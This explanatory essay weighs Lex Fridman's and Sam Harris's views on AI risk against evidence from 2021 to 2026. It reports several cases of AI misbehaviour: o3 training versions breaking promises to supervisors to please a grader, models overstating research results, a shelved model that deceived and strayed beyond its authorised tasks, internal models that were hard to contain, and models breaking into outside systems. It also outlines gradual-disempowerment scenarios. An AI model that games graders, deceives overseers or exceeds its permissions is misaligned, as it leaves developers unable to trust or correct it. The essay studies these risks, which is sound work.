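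The persuasion results are also a problem for Fridman's integration argument. He counts on machines having to convince people that they are safe, but machines may become very good at this whether or not they are safe. His funnel would therefore have to rely on records of what systems have done and on tests they cannot pass through persuasion, rather than on the impressions people form while working beside them.

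### Living with companions

Many people evidently choose to use chatbots as companions, so Fridman's hope for machine friends no longer depends on guesses about 2070. Replika, a chatbot companion app, had about 30 million users by 2024, according to *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025). In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one user says talking to chatbots eases loneliness and makes it easier to get through each day, while another says relying on them leads to avoiding "real connections".

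Accounts like these cannot show what the chatbots cause, since lonely people may be more likely to use them. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) addressed this problem by randomly assigning 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. On average, the chatbot had no measurable effect on people's social lives, but those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the chatbot.

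That result is mildly reassuring about short-term use by people who did not seek out a companion. It is weaker evidence about people who choose a companion and talk to it for years, and the trial's chatbots were nothing like the flawless humanoid robots Harris describes.

Ordinary assistants may affect friendships as well. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of them used AI mainly to get things done. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others and spent more time with people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again. Some said they had turned to other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Fridman imagines machines joining human society,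 but even a machine used only for tasks can give people fewer reasons to see each other.

### Fridman's later view of the danger

Fridman has become more explicit about extinction since 2021 without giving up his optimism. In June 2024, a year after signing the *Statement on AI Risk*, he interviewed the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence is almost certain to destroy humanity. In his introduction, Fridman said the engineers he talks to who build advanced AI tend to put the chance between 1 and 20 per cent. He gave no figure of his own there, but said he believed the future would be good and warned against ignoring the risks. Even so, a 20 per cent chance of extinction, the top of the engineers' range, would justify most of Harris's alarm.

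## Where they part, and the evidence since 2021

Fridman's case depends on AI systems improving slowly enough for people to watch them and learn which ones to trust. He says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he expects the rise to superintelligence to take "a period of decades". Harris asks why it should take so long, when a program had already mastered chess in less than a day.

### AlphaZero's four hours

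The program was DeepMind's AlphaZero. Harris recalls, without being sure of the figure, that it needed about four hours of play against itself to become the best chess player in the world, human or machine. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) give the same figure in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero started with random moves, knew only the rules, and overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours. Once fully trained, it played Stockfish 100 times without losing. The same method also beat leading programs at Go and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

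The four-hour figure is slightly misleading, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. A single chip would have needed more than two years. Chess also has exact rules and a clear result, so a computer can practise without testing anything in the outside world. Drug developers have to wait for patients to get better or worse, however many chips they have. DeepMind also trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so the copy that mastered chess had learned nothing about Go.

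Fridman makes roughly this objection when he says that having an exponential impact on the physical world is different. Harris expects machines eventually to surpass people, as they have in chess, at the hundred or so mental abilities that people care about most, and mentions recognising faces, detecting emotions and processing language. Language has since gone largely as he expected, but by a different route. Chatbots learned it from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers took years to make them fluent.

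### What doubling does and doesn't show

Harris also thinks that even people who are good at math have bad intuitions about exponential growth. He noticed this during COVID. He says things double several times without seeming to change much, and then "the last two stages of doubling swamp everything".

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles ten times ends at 1,024. If each doubling takes three months, the quantity is at 64, a sixteenth of its final level, a year before the end, and at 256, a quarter, six months before. Someone who judged the danger by the current level would feel fairly safe until quite late.

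But this doesn't show that AI will keep doubling. Epidemics stop doubling when they run short of people to infect, or when people start avoiding one another. The early part of the curve looks much the same whether or not it will level off soon. Judging the dispute about speed therefore requires measurements, and many are now available.

### How fast AI has improved

Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, typically by doing a few weeks of research and condensing it into a question whose answer a computer can check. Epoch once wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reported that the best score was about 5 per cent when Tier 4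 came out in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and solved the one problem that no AI had solved before.

The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. This makes little difference to the trend. Even if no model could have solved any of those 19 problems, a score of 5 per cent on the original 50 would be only about 8 per cent on the other 31.

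Research is harder than solving problems with known answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI systems 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two. The success rate was low, but the systems had no human help and little money, and AI had already settled several other open problems by then. For First Proof (2026), 30 expert reviewers graded full proofs of ten research problems in October 2026. The problems' solutions were known to fit on 12 pages. The best AI system, which had 24 hours, got nine right.

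Mathematics is still somewhat like chess, since a proof is either valid or not. Skill at AI research matters more for an intelligence explosion. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of that skill, the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, using eight open-ended research tasks and 24 human experts. A system that matched the best expert's score with half as much computing on experiments counted as twice as good. By this measure, leading models have doubled their skill about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that.

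Jaffe and Sherburn's estimate of the doubling time is based on eight tasks and less than a year of fast growth, so it could be far off. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months. A doubling time of three months means a 16-fold improvement over a year, while 1.7 months means about 133-fold and 5.0 months about fivefold. Even the slowest of these rates is very fast on Fridman's timescale of decades.

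TasteVal also gives the system its research problem, and AI is weaker at finding good problems and new ideas. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully succeeding, but their results are hard to interpret because the models already knew of the method.

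Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan defend something close to Fridman's view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come only as quickly as people and organisations change. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system, for example, still has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade patients to accept it. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

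So Harris was closer to right about how fast AI's abilities would grow, at least where a computer can check the answer, while Fridman may yet be right about how long society takes to change. But slow change in hospitals is only mildly reassuring about control, because a company that develops AI can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model runs, without waiting for anyone else to reorganise.

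### What self-driving cars show about trust

Fridman would say that such a company still has to win people's trust before its systems gain much power. Self-driving cars are the clearest case so far of machines that have had to win trust, and both men discussed them in 2021. Harris imagined a car that considers race when choosing whom to hit. He said engineers might intend this, or it might be an accident of how they trained the software, in which case "you didn't even know you engineered it that way". Fridman called these human problems and did not expect them to lead to disaster.

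The record of driverless cars since then mostly favours Fridman. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Harris had hoped for a much larger reduction, 99 per cent, and in deaths rather than injury crashes. If deaths fell by 82 per cent, his figure of 40,000 a year would drop to about 7,200, which would still be an enormous gain.

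The same report describes how Waymo lost some of the trust it had won. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

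This is how Fridman's funnel should work. The cars were given permission gradually, failed in public, and had part of that permission withdrawn while the damage was still small. But anyone could see the cars enter the closed road, the state had the power to stop them, and there is no sign that they drove better when officials were watching. The same might not be true of a superintelligence.

### Learning to please the judge

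Fridman's funnel is weakest against a system that has learned what its examiners want to see. Such a system is hard to detect because it acts just like a well-meaning one whenever the grader (the program that scores a model's work during training) rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

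The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader likes a certain style of computer code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it thought the grader liked, the model was following the grader rather than the users. They instilled the beliefs by training because a capable model that reads about a grader's preferences in its instructions may suspect a test. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time.

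Højmark and colleagues applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a test of honesty in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then cannot finish the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

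| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9 per cent figure is awkward for Fridman. An examiner known to reward honesty would see the late version do what it said it would 91 times out of 100, more often than the early version. The examiner would therefore probably trust the late version more, even though its honesty depends far more on what the examiner appears to want.

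The tests were narrow, mostly involved code, and used unfinished versions of o3, so they don't show that the released o3 behaved this way. The researchers' ability to detect the problem is also somewhat encouraging. Fridman's funnel could include such tests, and Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking during training as well as after release. But their method requires access to a model's training, which customers and most regulators don't have, so acceptance by society would rest largely on the developers' own testing.

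### Losing control through integration

Fridman thinks integration with society keeps AI aligned. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this integration could cause people to lose control, even if no AI system ever deceives anyone or tries to seize power.

Their argument starts from the reasons economies and governments serve people. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies need workers, who then spend their wages, and governments need taxpayers. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages and bargaining power together. A government that lived off taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens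 wanted.

Competition would push everyone to hand decisions to AI systems, because a company that had people check every decision would be slower than one that let its AI decide, and might go out of business. Each handover could pass Fridman's test, because the system might be safer and better at the job than the person it replaced. People might keep their off switches, but they could hardly use them once food, power and income all depended on the machines.

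An obvious reply is that people would notice and vote to stop it. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments listen to them because they vote and own property. Citizens who lived on dividends or a basic income might keep their influence the same way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That raises the question of why nobody interrupts it. California took Waymo off its freeways when the company was already giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week, so the cars' popularity did not stop the state from restricting them.

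Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to organise against them. The comparison with pensioners is also less reassuring than it looks, because pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work. Nobody has seen a democracy in which almost no citizen's labour matters. The argument shows that a society could lose control gradually even if its machines behave well, but it is much less certain that voters would let this happen. Harris's complaint about COVID, that people could not agree on the basic facts even in an emergency, is a reason not to count on voters to prevent it.

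### Reckless scientists

Harris also doubts that the people who build AI will hold back when they should. His examples of decent scientists acting recklessly included the first nuclear test, Trinity; James Watson's race to find the structure of DNA; and the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. He thinks such people act partly from curiosity and partly from ambition, and imagines one of them looking at the switch and thinking, "This is where I'll get my Nobel Prize."

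The collider is his weakest example. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years, so equivalent collisions had already happened many times without destroying it. Before the Trinity test, physicists had at least calculated whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. Harris is right that they got other things wrong. The Castle Bravo test of 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. But for the collider and Trinity, the two cases that might have ended the world, scientists could use well-understood physics to estimate the danger beforehand. Developers of superintelligence have no comparable theory or natural precedent, so the same boldness would be more dangerous in AI than in physics.

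Watson's rivalry with Linus Pauling is closer to that between AI companies, since a company that delays a model may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't. Even so, companies sometimes delay. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The model had reportedly been more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

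This is real restraint, and OpenAI gave something up to exercise it. The decision also supports Fridman's expectation that people will check systems before giving them more responsibility. But it was a decision about release, and OpenAI can still run a model internally without releasing it to the public.

### Models that stay inside

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

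Keeping a dangerous model from the public is sensible if the main worry is misuse by customers, but it does much less to prevent loss of control. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Internal tests can also fail for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes models that broke into real outside systems after people set up their tests incorrectly.

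Fridman could answer that the employees are part of society too, and that their alarm shows the funnel working. This is partly right, because they know the systems better than any customer or regulator and have shown they will object. But they are few, they work for companies in a race, and they may come to rely on the models they are supposed to judge. Fridman argued that AI would have to be accepted by people before it became superintelligent. A model that helps its developers build a stronger one needs the trust of only a few hundred people to get that far.
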